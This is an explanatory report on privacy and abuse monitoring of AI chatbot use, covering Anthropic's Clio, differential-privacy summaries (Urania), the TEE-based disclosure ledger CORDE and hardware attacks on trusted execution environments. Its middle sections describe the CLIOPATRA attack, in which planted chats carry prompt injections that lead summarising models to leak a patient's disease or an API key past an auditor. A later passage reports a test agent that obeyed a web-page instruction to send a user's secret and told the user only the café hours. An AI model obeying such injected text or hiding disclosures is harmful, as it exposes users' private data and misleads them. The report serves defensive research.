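This result depends on how well the auditor recognises private information. The researchers tested it on 1,237 descriptions, after adding invented private details to about half of them, and it classified 98% correctly. This is good evidence that the auditor detects a name or an address, but much weaker evidence that it detects descriptions that identify someone only to a reader who already knows a little about them.

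Finding no leaks in one sample also doesn't rule out rare leaks. If the 5,000 conversations formed 50 clusters and 6% of all such clusters leaked, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding no leaks in those 50.

### Safety staff use a different version

Anthropic's safety staff run Clio without the minimum cluster size or the privacy audit so they can find accounts that break the rules. They can also trace the results back to individual accounts. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* calls this "a different version of Clio" and says only a small number of authorised staff can see the results.

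The test that found no private information in cluster descriptions is therefore weak evidence about safety runs, where privacy depends mainly on access control. These runs can include some API traffic as well as consumer chats. Anthropic excludes certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) agreements.

In one safety run, Clio found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules. A few Trust and Safety employees, who have permission to read flagged conversations, investigated the accounts. They concluded that the accounts were being used together to produce spam, and removed them.

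Staff found two other kinds of abuse in a similar way. Many accounts were using the same complex prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play, and several others were reselling access to Claude. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it caught some attempts that a search for matching text would have missed.

Anthropic says it doesn't automatically act against accounts based on a cluster. If 3% of the conversations in a cluster of 10,000 don't belong there, automatic bans would affect the people behind 300 unrelated conversations.

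Staff also use Clio when they don't know what to look for. They ran it after Anthropic released a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) describes a related method that Anthropic uses to protect that computer-use feature.

Before the 2024 US elections, Claude picked out conversations about American politics and voting, and Clio grouped them. Most of the election-related accounts that staff removed had used Claude for ordinary campaigning, which Anthropic's rules forbid. A government could use the same method to watch its critics. Tamkin and colleagues list misuse of Clio as a risk and rely on access controls, retention limits and minimal data collection to prevent it.

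### Finding a classifier's mistakes

Clio can also show where a safety classifier goes wrong. A model rated each of 500,000 sampled conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning it seemed. The researchers compared each cluster's average rating with how often Anthropic's existing classifiers had flagged its conversations. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the researchers looked at the clusters where the measures differed.

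The classifiers wrongly flagged people asking for help with CVs, programmers asking about security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a character could do. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

However, the comparison relies on one model's rating being correct. If that model and the classifiers make the same mistake on one kind of conversation, a cluster of those conversations won't stand out.

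### An attack with planted conversations

The research version of Clio is supposed to hide each person's conversation among many others. An attacker can try to defeat this by supplying those other conversations.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested the idea on their own copy of Clio in *CLIOPATRA*. They took 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public dataset, and added one invented conversation that included a patient's age, gender, symptoms and disease. They repeated the test with 100 such conversations.

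The attacker in these tests knows the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and has a list of possible diseases. The attacker also knows which models Clio uses and the minimum cluster size. The attacker can open accounts, send chats and read the published descriptions, and needs no help from anyone at Anthropic.

If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker plants 49 chats that resemble the target's. If Clio puts them in the same cluster as the target's chat, the cluster is just large enough to publish. The attacker also uses the planted chats to instruct the models that write the summaries to include the medical history, a technique known as prompt injection. Since the planted chats contain no medical history, any disease in the description must come from someone else's conversation.

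A language model that guessed from the age, gender and symptom alone named the right disease for 22% of targets. The table shows the attack's results with different model families running Clio. In the second column, the attacker guesses when the descriptions reveal nothing. The third column counts only cases where the attacker got an answer from a description.

| Models running Clio | Right disease, guesses included | Attacker found an answer in a description | Share of those answers that were right |
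|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure, that the attack works in "up to 65% of cases", applies to Qwen. With Claude, the model Anthropic uses to run Clio, the attack worked in 17% of cases, and in 26% when the attacker knew five symptoms.

The attack succeeded much less often with more data. With Claude models and five known symptoms, it revealed the disease of 8% of targets among 10,000 chats and 2% among 100,000. Every answer it gave was still correct. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even 2% is a serious failure, because privacy has to hold for every person in the data and not just on average.

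The method also extracted the user's API key from 56 of 100 invented requests to build an app. Each request asked for the key to appear exactly as written, which made it easier to extract. For the other 44 requests, the first summary had left out the key, so the method could not extract it.

### The auditor missed every leak

Clio's automated auditor should have removed these descriptions. Annamalai and colleagues gave it 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted a disease, and it flagged none. More than half received the top score of 5. Using a stronger model as the auditor did not improve the results.

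The auditor's explanation was that the descriptions contained no names or places and that ages, genders and symptoms are common. Each detail is common on its own, but the attacker was looking for a patient of a known age and gender with a known symptom, and a description doesn't show the auditor what its reader already knows.

A human reviewer might be suspicious of a cluster that described one patient so closely, so the researchers also tried disguising the description as a request for help with a medical paper that mentioned the disease. With Claude models, only about 15% of the disguised descriptions contained the age, gender or symptoms, compared with all of them without the disguise. The attack still worked on 25% of targets, down from 26% before.

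OpenAI, Microsoft and Google have similar systems for studying usage. Annamalai and colleagues outline possible attacks on these systems but didn't test them. OpenAI's system uses fixed labels and publishes only totals for at least 100 users, which leaves less room for a planted instruction to produce free text.

### Anthropic's reply and the 2026 audit

The researchers told Anthropic about the attack before publishing. They report that Anthropic commented on how feasible it was, acknowledged the general risk, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter limits on access to Clio.

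In August 2026 Anthropic widened access to the results of Clio, which had by then become Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an AI evaluation organisation, designed their own studies, each using about 250,000 conversations. The outside researchers saw only descriptions and totals, which Anthropic also published.

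Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes the precautions. Staff read every cluster description before releasing it. Anthropic also gave the descriptions to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify someone. They identified no one but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster and to make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases.

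The audit is good evidence that an outsider can't easily identify people from those published results. But it provides little evidence about planted conversations, because the specialists received finished clusters and couldn't plant any beforehand.

Anthropic considered that attack separately and judged it possible, but thought the effort would be "far out of proportion to the reward". An attacker wouldn't know the dates of the sample until after the study. The planted chats would also have to be selected in random sampling, grouped into the right cluster and missed by human reviewers.

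Sampling makes it hard to extract one particular person's secret. Suppose Anthropic samples one conversation in 1,000. An attacker could use a script to send the 49,000 or so chats needed to get 49 planted ones into the sample, but couldn't change the 0.1% chance that the sample includes the target's conversation. The attack would almost always fail unless the target used Claude very heavily. An attacker willing to expose any of thousands of people would have better odds, but Annamalai and colleagues haven't tested an attack on many people at once.

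They reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious users reportedly already send Claude huge numbers of conversations. They also doubt that better filters will be enough, and recommend a mathematical guarantee. They tested a system with such a guarantee, which one of them, Kairouz, helped develop.

### What differential privacy promises

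Minimum cluster sizes also can't always hide a small category, as Anthropic acknowledges, because readers can sometimes infer it from the others. If a report on a cluster of 100 conversations shows low frustration in 70% and medium frustration in 29%, readers can work out that one user was highly frustrated, even if the system suppressed that category for being too small. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a privacy harm unless it helps to expose someone.

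Adding random noise to the published totals prevents this kind of subtraction. Differential privacy sets the amount of noise needed by limiting how much any one record can change what the system publishes.

Let D be a set of conversations and D′ the same set with one conversation removed. Let M be the procedure that turns conversations into a report, including its random noise. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible reports,

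Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A small ε means that the report looks almost the same with or without the conversation. The term δ is a small allowance for cases where the first part of the limit fails.

Suppose 12 conversations in a sample are about bankruptcy, including Anna's. Without hers there would be 11. The system adds a random whole number x to the count, choosing each x with probability proportional to e^(−ε|x|). For ε = 1 and δ = 0, the chances are as follows.

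| Published total | Chance with Anna's conversation | Chance without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 17% |
| 11 | 17% | 46% |
| 12 | 46% | 17% |
| 13 | 17% | 6% |

In each row, one chance is about 2.7 (e^1) times the other. An attacker who thinks it equally likely that Anna did or didn't discuss bankruptcy, and then sees a total of 12, can be only 73% sure that she did. This holds even if the attacker knows about all the other conversations, or wrote them. With ε = 5, the factor is about 148, and the attacker could be 99% sure.

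Noise of one or two barely affects a total of 12,000, but it can overwhelm a total of three. Rare subjects therefore suffer most.

### Urania: summaries from noisy keywords

*URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies differential privacy to summaries of chatbot use. Like Clio, the system first summarises each conversation and turns the summary into numbers. It then adds noise when it chooses the cluster centres and when it counts the conversations in each cluster. It skips clusters whose noisy count is too small.

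Next, a model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts how often each keyword occurs in a cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones. Another model writes the description from those keywords alone. This last step can't weaken the guarantee, which holds under any processing of the noisy results.

This design also greatly limits what an instruction hidden in a planted chat can do. The instruction never reaches the model that writes the description, and at most it can influence which five keywords that chat contributes.

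Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio on a public set of chats and measured how many of the simplified version's topics Urania recovered.

| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | ε for keywords | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | No limit | 90.7% |
| Very low | 10 | 5 | 72.3% |
| Low | 8 | 4 | 46.1% |
| Medium | 4 | 2 | 27.1% |
| High | 2 | 1 | 7.8% |

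Without noise, the keyword method recovers most topics, so the noise causes most of the loss. Between the weakest and strongest settings, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest setting isn't strict, because choosing the keyword list and checking cluster sizes each add 1 to ε, for a total of 5. In the worst case, that value could leave the attacker in Anna's case 99% sure, though most real attackers would learn far less.

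The descriptions also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

Language models that compared the two systems' descriptions nevertheless chose Urania's 62–70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because in a separate test both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Liu and colleagues suspect that human judges would notice the lost detail more.

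Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a simplified Urania with ε = 25. At that value the formal guarantee gives almost no protection, since e^25 is about 72 billion. The noise still helped in practice, because it sometimes put an unrelated disease in a description. With Claude models, 48% of the attacker's confident answers were right, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50 the figure was 65%, and with Qwen models it was 100%.

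Urania's guarantee covers each conversation separately, but most people have more than one. If Anna had ten conversations about her bankruptcy and ε were 1 for each, the limit on what all ten together could reveal would be e^10, or about 22,000. Protecting everything a person writes would take more noise, and Liu and colleagues leave that problem open.

### Why a private summary can't name an abuser

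Suppose a system did protect everything each person writes, and one user was planning a cyberattack. Let S be all the reports that name that user's account. If the user had never sent anything, no correct report could name the account, so Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] would be 0. The formula then becomes

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ = δ

Annamalai and colleagues set δ to one in 100,000. At that value, the system could name the attacker at most once in 100,000 runs. A better detector wouldn't help, because any procedure that gives Anna this guarantee also gives it to the attacker.

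Clio's research version gives no such guarantee, but it has the same limit in practice. It drops small clusters, so someone who works alone or with a few accounts doesn't appear in the results. Raising the minimum size, as Anthropic plans, would better protect innocent users but also hide larger groups of abusers. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove that a particular kind of misuse isn't happening.

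A private summary can still reveal a new kind of misuse once enough people take part. If hundreds of accounts start using Claude for the same new fraud, the resulting cluster doesn't depend on any one account. A fixed keyword list in Urania makes new misuse harder to detect, because a new fraud may not match any keyword. Urania can also build its list from the conversations, but it adds a word only after that word appears in enough of them.

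When a research run turns up violations of Anthropic's rules, the company already passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team. These show the team what people are doing without identifying them. The team could then write a classifier for the new fraud and run it on individual accounts, but that would bring back alerts about single accounts, like those of OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, along with their false flags.

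The team also has to check that the description is right. Anthropic warns that Clio's descriptions tend to overstate harm, partly because the instructions for writing them favour clear accounts of harmful behaviour. For example, Clio may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". If an analyst asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer, the model will find a fault in all of them. Someone with permission has to read some of the conversations to tell a real fraud from an exaggerated label.

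## CORDE: sealed hardware that records every disclosure

OpenAI's preview of Private Safety Processing (PSP) doesn't explain how a customer could check that it receives every alert OpenAI receives, or that nothing else leaves with the alert. CORDE, a research prototype from the company Acompany, is meant to make both checks possible. It runs the model in isolated hardware called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Before anything based on a user's data can leave the TEE, CORDE records the exact contents, the recipient and a reason in a log that the user can inspect.

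Shiina and colleagues described the system in November 2026. Its guarantees depend on confidential computing, the general name for processing data inside TEEs.

### How the hardware keeps its operator out

Cloud companies usually use a program called a hypervisor to divide each physical computer into several virtual machines. The hypervisor can normally read and change everything in a virtual machine's memory, so whoever controls it can read prompts while the model processes them. Background checks and access rules make this less likely, but as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead point out in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), these measures don't change the machine's underlying design.

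SEV-SNP is AMD's technology for turning a whole virtual machine into a TEE. A security processor inside the chip creates a separate encryption key for each virtual machine and never reveals it to the hypervisor. The chip encrypts data when writing it to main memory and decrypts it when reading it back, so a hypervisor that reads the memory directly gets only encrypted data.

Encryption alone would not prevent tampering, because a hypervisor could swap two encrypted blocks or restore an old one without being able to read them. The chip therefore checks each memory access and raises an error if the hypervisor has moved or replaced a block.

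The operator can still switch the virtual machine off or observe when it is busy. It also controls the network and the disks, so software in the TEE has to encrypt whatever it sends or stores. Intel sells a similar technology called TDX.

### From a measurement to a connection

Isolation is little help to customers who don't know what is running. An operator could start an ordinary virtual machine and claim it was protected, or alter the program before loading it. Remote attestation lets customers check for both.

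As the virtual machine starts, AMD's security processor computes a fingerprint of its initial contents, called a measurement. It goes through memory one page (a small block) at a time and hashes each page together with the result so far:

m_i = H(m_(i−1), hash of page i, its address, its type, its permissions)

This is a hash chain, like those used in access logs, so any change to the pages or their order changes the final value. The measurement covers the firmware, the core of the operating system and the startup settings, but not files loaded later. CORDE loads its language model later, so the measured software contains the expected hashes of the model's files and starts the model only if the files match.

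The security processor puts the measurement in a report and signs the report with a key derived from secrets built into the chip. The customer checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the measurement with the expected one. The customer should also check that debugging is off and that the firmware has no known flaws.

A valid report shows that a genuine TEE is running the expected software somewhere. To show that the customer's connection ends inside that TEE, the software creates a new key pair for the connection and puts a hash of the public key in the signed report. If the hash matches the key the customer sees, only the software in the TEE can decrypt what the customer sends. The customer can also supply a random number for the report to include, so that the operator can't reuse an old report.

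Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a chat system from Stanford that follows this order. The user's computer requires proof from both the server's main processor and its GPU before it sends any prompt.

### GPUs

Large language models run mostly on GPUs, so protecting only the main processor would leave prompts exposed. NVIDIA introduced the first commercial GPU with confidential computing in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. In confidential computing mode, the system encrypts data and commands passing between the processor's TEE and the GPU, and the GPU produces its own signed attestation.

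Customers then have to trust NVIDIA as well as AMD or Intel. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, tried to find out how the H100's protection works. NVIDIA has published some of the driver code, but most of the security components are closed, so the researchers had to intercept messages between components to infer what several of them do.

The H100 also leaves its own memory and the direct links between GPUs unencrypted, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), while the newer B100 encrypts both. Large models need several GPUs, and *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that even on the newer Blackwell generation, customers can't yet use attestation to verify the software and routing tables that control the links between GPUs.

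Speed is no longer a major obstacle. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a speed loss of about 1–3% with good settings and 30–40% with poor ones. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells this technology, but they compared the same machine with protection on and off. Cryptography can also prove which model produced an answer, without special hardware, but it slows the model by several orders of magnitude, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*.

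### What attestation does not prove

Attestation shows which code is running, but not that the code is harmless. If a program contains a hidden backdoor, the hardware will still sign a correct measurement of that program. A reviewer therefore has to read or test the program and then publish the measurement of the version they approved.

The same limit applies to safety software. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves an AI agent's answer went through a particular safety filter. The system detected every simulated attempt to change the filter, the proof or the answer. But one of the filters tested, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe content, and the proof is equally valid when the filter misses something.

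Jin and colleagues also require the filter's code to be public, so that users can compute the expected measurement. This lets a dishonest developer look for ways around the filter. A provider that let customers inspect its misuse detector would help attackers in the same way, though it could limit that risk by showing the detector only to an auditor.

### Confine or declare

CORDE stands for "Confine-OR-Declare Enforcement". By default, user data and anything the system derives from it, such as a summary or a search query, stay inside the TEE. Making any of this visible to the provider or a third party counts as a disclosure, but sending an encrypted reply that only the user can read does not.

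To declare a disclosure, the system records whose data it is, exactly what will leave, who will receive it and why. Let D_u(t) be all disclosures of user u's data before time t, and R_u(t) the records that u receives from a successful read starting at t. The system guarantees that every disclosure in D_u(t) has a matching record in R_u(t).

A read may also fail, because the provider can switch the system off or lose data. The user then gets an error rather than a shortened list that looks complete.

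The rule does not limit how much a provider may take. A provider could have full transcripts sent to its staff, as long as it let users see that it had done so. CORDE could therefore work with Anthropic's style of human review as well as OpenAI's narrow alerts.

### The inference service and the ledger

CORDE has two parts, each in its own TEE. The inference service runs the model and the agent software that calls outside tools. The ledger stores the declarations.

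Before the agent sends any data out, it submits the record to the ledger. The ledger commits the record (adds it permanently to the log) and sends back a confirmation. The agent sends the data only after receiving this confirmation, so no data leaves if the ledger can't commit the record.

The agent software enforces this order through Rust, a programming language that can rule out many mistakes before a program runs. CORDE wraps each piece of user data in a label that identifies its owner. Functions that send data out accept only values marked as declared, and the program can get such a value only after the ledger has confirmed the record. Sending the value uses it up, so the program can't send it twice under one record. An automated checker also looks for code that could bypass these functions, for example by writing a prompt to a file.

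The ledger numbers each user's records. A user who requests their records sends a random number with the request. The ledger replies with a signed statement containing that random number and the latest record number, say 8. The user should then receive valid records 1 to 8. If someone between the ledger and the user removes record 5, the user will see the gap. Renumbering the other records wouldn't hide it, because the signed evidence for each record includes its number.

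A provider could still run two genuine ledgers, declare disclosures in one and show users the other. This is the split-view attack described earlier, and attestation wouldn't expose it, because both ledgers would run the approved software. Each ledger in CORDE therefore creates its own key pair inside the TEE and uses the public key as its identity. Every copy of the inference service writes to only one ledger and identifies that ledger to users before they send any data. Users then accept only records signed under that ledger's key.

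Saved conversations need similar protection. A user who returns later may reach a different copy of the inference service, which must decrypt the earlier messages. If the provider could give the decryption key to altered software, that software could leak the conversation without declaring it. The ledger therefore holds the key and releases it only to a copy that has the approved measurement and writes to the same ledger.

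This makes the ledger hard to replace. It runs on several machines and keeps working if some fail, but the keys may be lost if too many fail at once. Users could then lose their saved conversations and the ability to verify past disclosures.

### One safety alert, as an illustration

The following illustration adds a misuse detector to the design by Shiina and colleagues, who did not build one. The detector's alerts consist of a category and a severity, like OpenAI's.

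Take the earlier example of the programmer at a hospital software company whose requests, including one for an infusion pump's default passwords, looked suspicious only in combination. A detector inside the inference service reads them together and raises an alert. The agent software submits this record to the ledger:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| User | Programmer 17 |
| Recipient | AI provider |
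| Exact contents | Category: cyberattack. Severity: high |
| Reason | Automated safety review found a pattern across requests |

The ledger commits the alert as the programmer's record 8 and sends a confirmation. The alert then goes to the provider. The programmer can retrieve record 8 and see everything the provider received. If the detector had attached the request about passwords, that text would be in the record too. If the provider had altered the software to skip the ledger, the measurement would have changed, and customers who check it would have refused to connect.

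CORDE would therefore address a weakness of PSP, whose customers can't independently confirm that they see every alert. But it would also warn attackers. The programmer can read record 8 before the provider receives the alert, so a thief who had stolen the programmer's login could read it too and change tactics. Treating the whole company as one user would let its security team control who reads the log, but the team would also see what the system had disclosed about every employee.

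The provider may want more detail than "cyberattack, high" before it acts. It could ask an AI agent inside the TEE to study the conversation and write a summary, which would go out as record 9. Shiina and colleagues tried this kind of investigation with invented data. A user told an agent a reference number, asked it to keep the number secret, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the number to another address. The agent obeyed and told the user only the opening hours.

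CORDE didn't stop the leak, but the log showed the secret in the outgoing request. The user reported the incident without revealing the secret. A second agent read the saved conversation inside the TEE and correctly told the provider that the web page had caused the leak. It left the secret out because it had been instructed to. If it had included the secret by mistake, the user would have found out from the log only after the provider had received it.

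A rigged detector could still encode a secret across several alerts. The user would see every alert, but the log wouldn't show how to decode them. Shiina and colleagues acknowledge that CORDE doesn't limit how much a series of disclosures reveals in total.

### What the tests measured

The researchers ran CORDE on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The inference service ran the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on one H100 GPU, in a virtual machine protected by SEV-SNP. The ledger ran on three small machines with the same protection.

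The researchers measured the overhead of declarations using AppWorld, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks on simulated versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Each call to a service left the TEE and needed its own record. They ran 723 tasks with CORDE and again without the declarations.

| | Without declarations | With CORDE |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 153.66 s | 154.34 s |
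| Calls to outside services per task | 18.54 | 18.54 |
| Time spent declaring, per task | None | 0.80 s |
| Tasks solved | 96 of 723 | 96 of 723 |

The declarations added 0.44% to the average time. Both versions ran in a TEE, so this figure excludes the time that confidential computing adds. The percentage is small partly because the model was slow. If faster hardware cut a task to 15 seconds and the agent made the same calls, 0.8 seconds of declarations would add about 5%.

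The comparison holds despite the low success rate, because the agent made the same calls and gave the same answers in both versions. The delay would hardly matter for safety alerts, because one declaration took about 43 milliseconds and most sessions should produce no alert.

In a separate test, the ledger alone committed about 880 declarations per second, each containing a kilobyte of text. With 64 requests in progress at once, 95% finished within 153 milliseconds. With 256, 95% finished within 399 milliseconds, and throughput did not increase. Shiina and colleagues estimate that one ledger could serve about 7,300 AppWorld tasks at the same time. It would take about 11 seconds to commit the roughly 10,000 flags in the earlier example of 10 million sessions.

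The researchers also tested CORDE's record-keeping. The simulated services received 13,402 requests, and each matched one record in the log. When the researchers deliberately made the ledger fail, the corresponding requests did not go out. These tests show that the prototype works under the conditions tried, but the researchers don't claim a formal proof.

### What users still have to assume

CORDE assumes that the provider won't cheat in ways that users could detect. This is plausible for a large company with a reputation to lose, but less so for a small company or one acting under a secret government order. Even a large company might destroy a log and gamble that users would blame a crash, because the resulting error can look the same as one caused by an accident.

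Detection also requires users to read their records. If 2% of users do so, independently of one another, and a provider takes 100 users' transcripts without good reason, the chance that at least one of them notices is about 87%, compared with 2% if it takes only one user's transcript. Software could automatically check the records for any disclosure longer than a category and a severity, which would protect people who never open the log.

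Someone also has to examine the code. The automated checker took under eight minutes to cover the agent's main logic and the library code it calls, 41,622 low-level statements in total. It did not cover vLLM, the large program that runs the model, or the code that identifies users and connects to outside tools. Users or their auditors have to trust those parts or review them by other means. Updating any of the attested software changes the measurement, so a provider that updates often would need frequent reviews.

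CORDE's threat model leaves out side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing or the pattern of memory use. This is a serious omission, although *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls it standard practice and leaves them out of its own design for private inference. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) notes that most deployments ignore such leaks and leave application developers to deal with them. The researchers recovered users' prompts on machines with Intel's TDX by watching which parts of memory a language model's software used while it prepared the text. CORDE's log would not record such a leak, because the software never sent anything.

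CORDE's software also rejects any attempt to process two people's data together. A detector could compare one person's requests over a month, but it couldn't detect an attack split across accounts. If an attacker used each account only once, the detector would be limited in much the same way as the single-session monitors that Brown and colleagues tested.

Allowing such comparisons would conflict with the log. Suppose an alert named two linked accounts, one belonging to an attacker and the other to an innocent customer whose requests happened to look similar. If both account holders could read the alert's exact contents, each would learn about the other.

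Once data has left, CORDE has no control over it and can't show who at the provider read it.

### Physical attacks on the hardware

In autumn 2025 two groups of researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat its TEE. Both placed a small device between the memory and the motherboard. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that both attacks relied on how server chips encrypt memory, since the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. This method lets chips protect large amounts of memory, but it leaves patterns that an observer can exploit.

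A team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham defeated Intel and AMD protection with Battering RAM, a device they built that costs less than €50. The university says an attacker could get the necessary access through data-centre maintenance staff or large-scale government surveillance, and would leave no trace. SecurityWeek reports that the device worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory.

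*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended such attacks to DDR5, which the newest servers use, and put the cost of the equipment at under $1,000. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, as Schneier notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A stranger who got into a data centre would find that difficult, but the company running the server already has that control.

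Chuang and colleagues took an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date and extracted the secret key it uses to sign attestations. They could then sign attestation reports for software running without protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer.

A forged attestation would defeat CORDE without altering the ledger. A provider could run an altered inference service that copied every prompt and declared nothing, while customers still saw the approved measurement and had valid, complete logs with no entries.

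| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 30 September 2025 | 28 October 2025 |
| Access needed | Physical access to the motherboard | Physical access and control of the operating system |
| Memory affected | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Intel's reply | Outside the scope of its protection | Same |
| AMD's reply | Outside its threat model | Same, with no fix planned |

Intel (2025) said it would not list the first attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws, because it had never promised full protection against people with physical access. It said a feature on some newer chips adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and advised customers to understand how well their provider guards its machines. Intel did not change this position in its notice on *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states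 that the company plans no mitigations.

The vendors' position is consistent with what they had published, and guarded data centres do make it harder for outsiders to attach a device. But a customer may want CORDE because it doesn't trust the AI provider. The provider's staff can't easily reach machines rented from Microsoft, but if the provider owns the data centre, the customer has to trust it not to tamper with the hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that some services now verify where a machine is, or accept only listed processors in locations known to be secure.

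Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how software alone could extract the secret that attestation relies on in AMD's Milan processors, an older generation. Customers can refuse attestations from affected chips, but only once the flaw is public.

### Related designs at Anthropic and Apple

Anthropic studied similar hardware a year before its 30-day retention rule. With the security company Pattern Labs, it published *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a report on design principles and security risks. In *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, Anthropic describes tools that would let a server read users' data only if it can prove it is trustworthy. Anthropic also aimed to protect its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

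Apple already offers a service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which handles AI requests from Apple devices on servers designed to keep Apple from reading them. Apple records the approved software in a public transparency log, which Shiina and colleagues suggest as a model for publishing CORDE's measurements. In June 2026, NVIDIA confirmed that PCC was using its protected GPUs and expanding beyond Apple's own data centres to Google's cloud, according to The Context's *Privacy Is Going Into the Silicon* (2026). Google Cloud says its part of the system combines these GPUs with Intel's TDX.

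Neither company is known to use these designs for abuse monitoring. Anthropic's published work is about protecting data and models during inference. Its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards put records in the customer's cloud storage instead. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private clouds by mid-2027. If they do, they will have to decide what a safety system inside the TEE may send out and whether users can see it.
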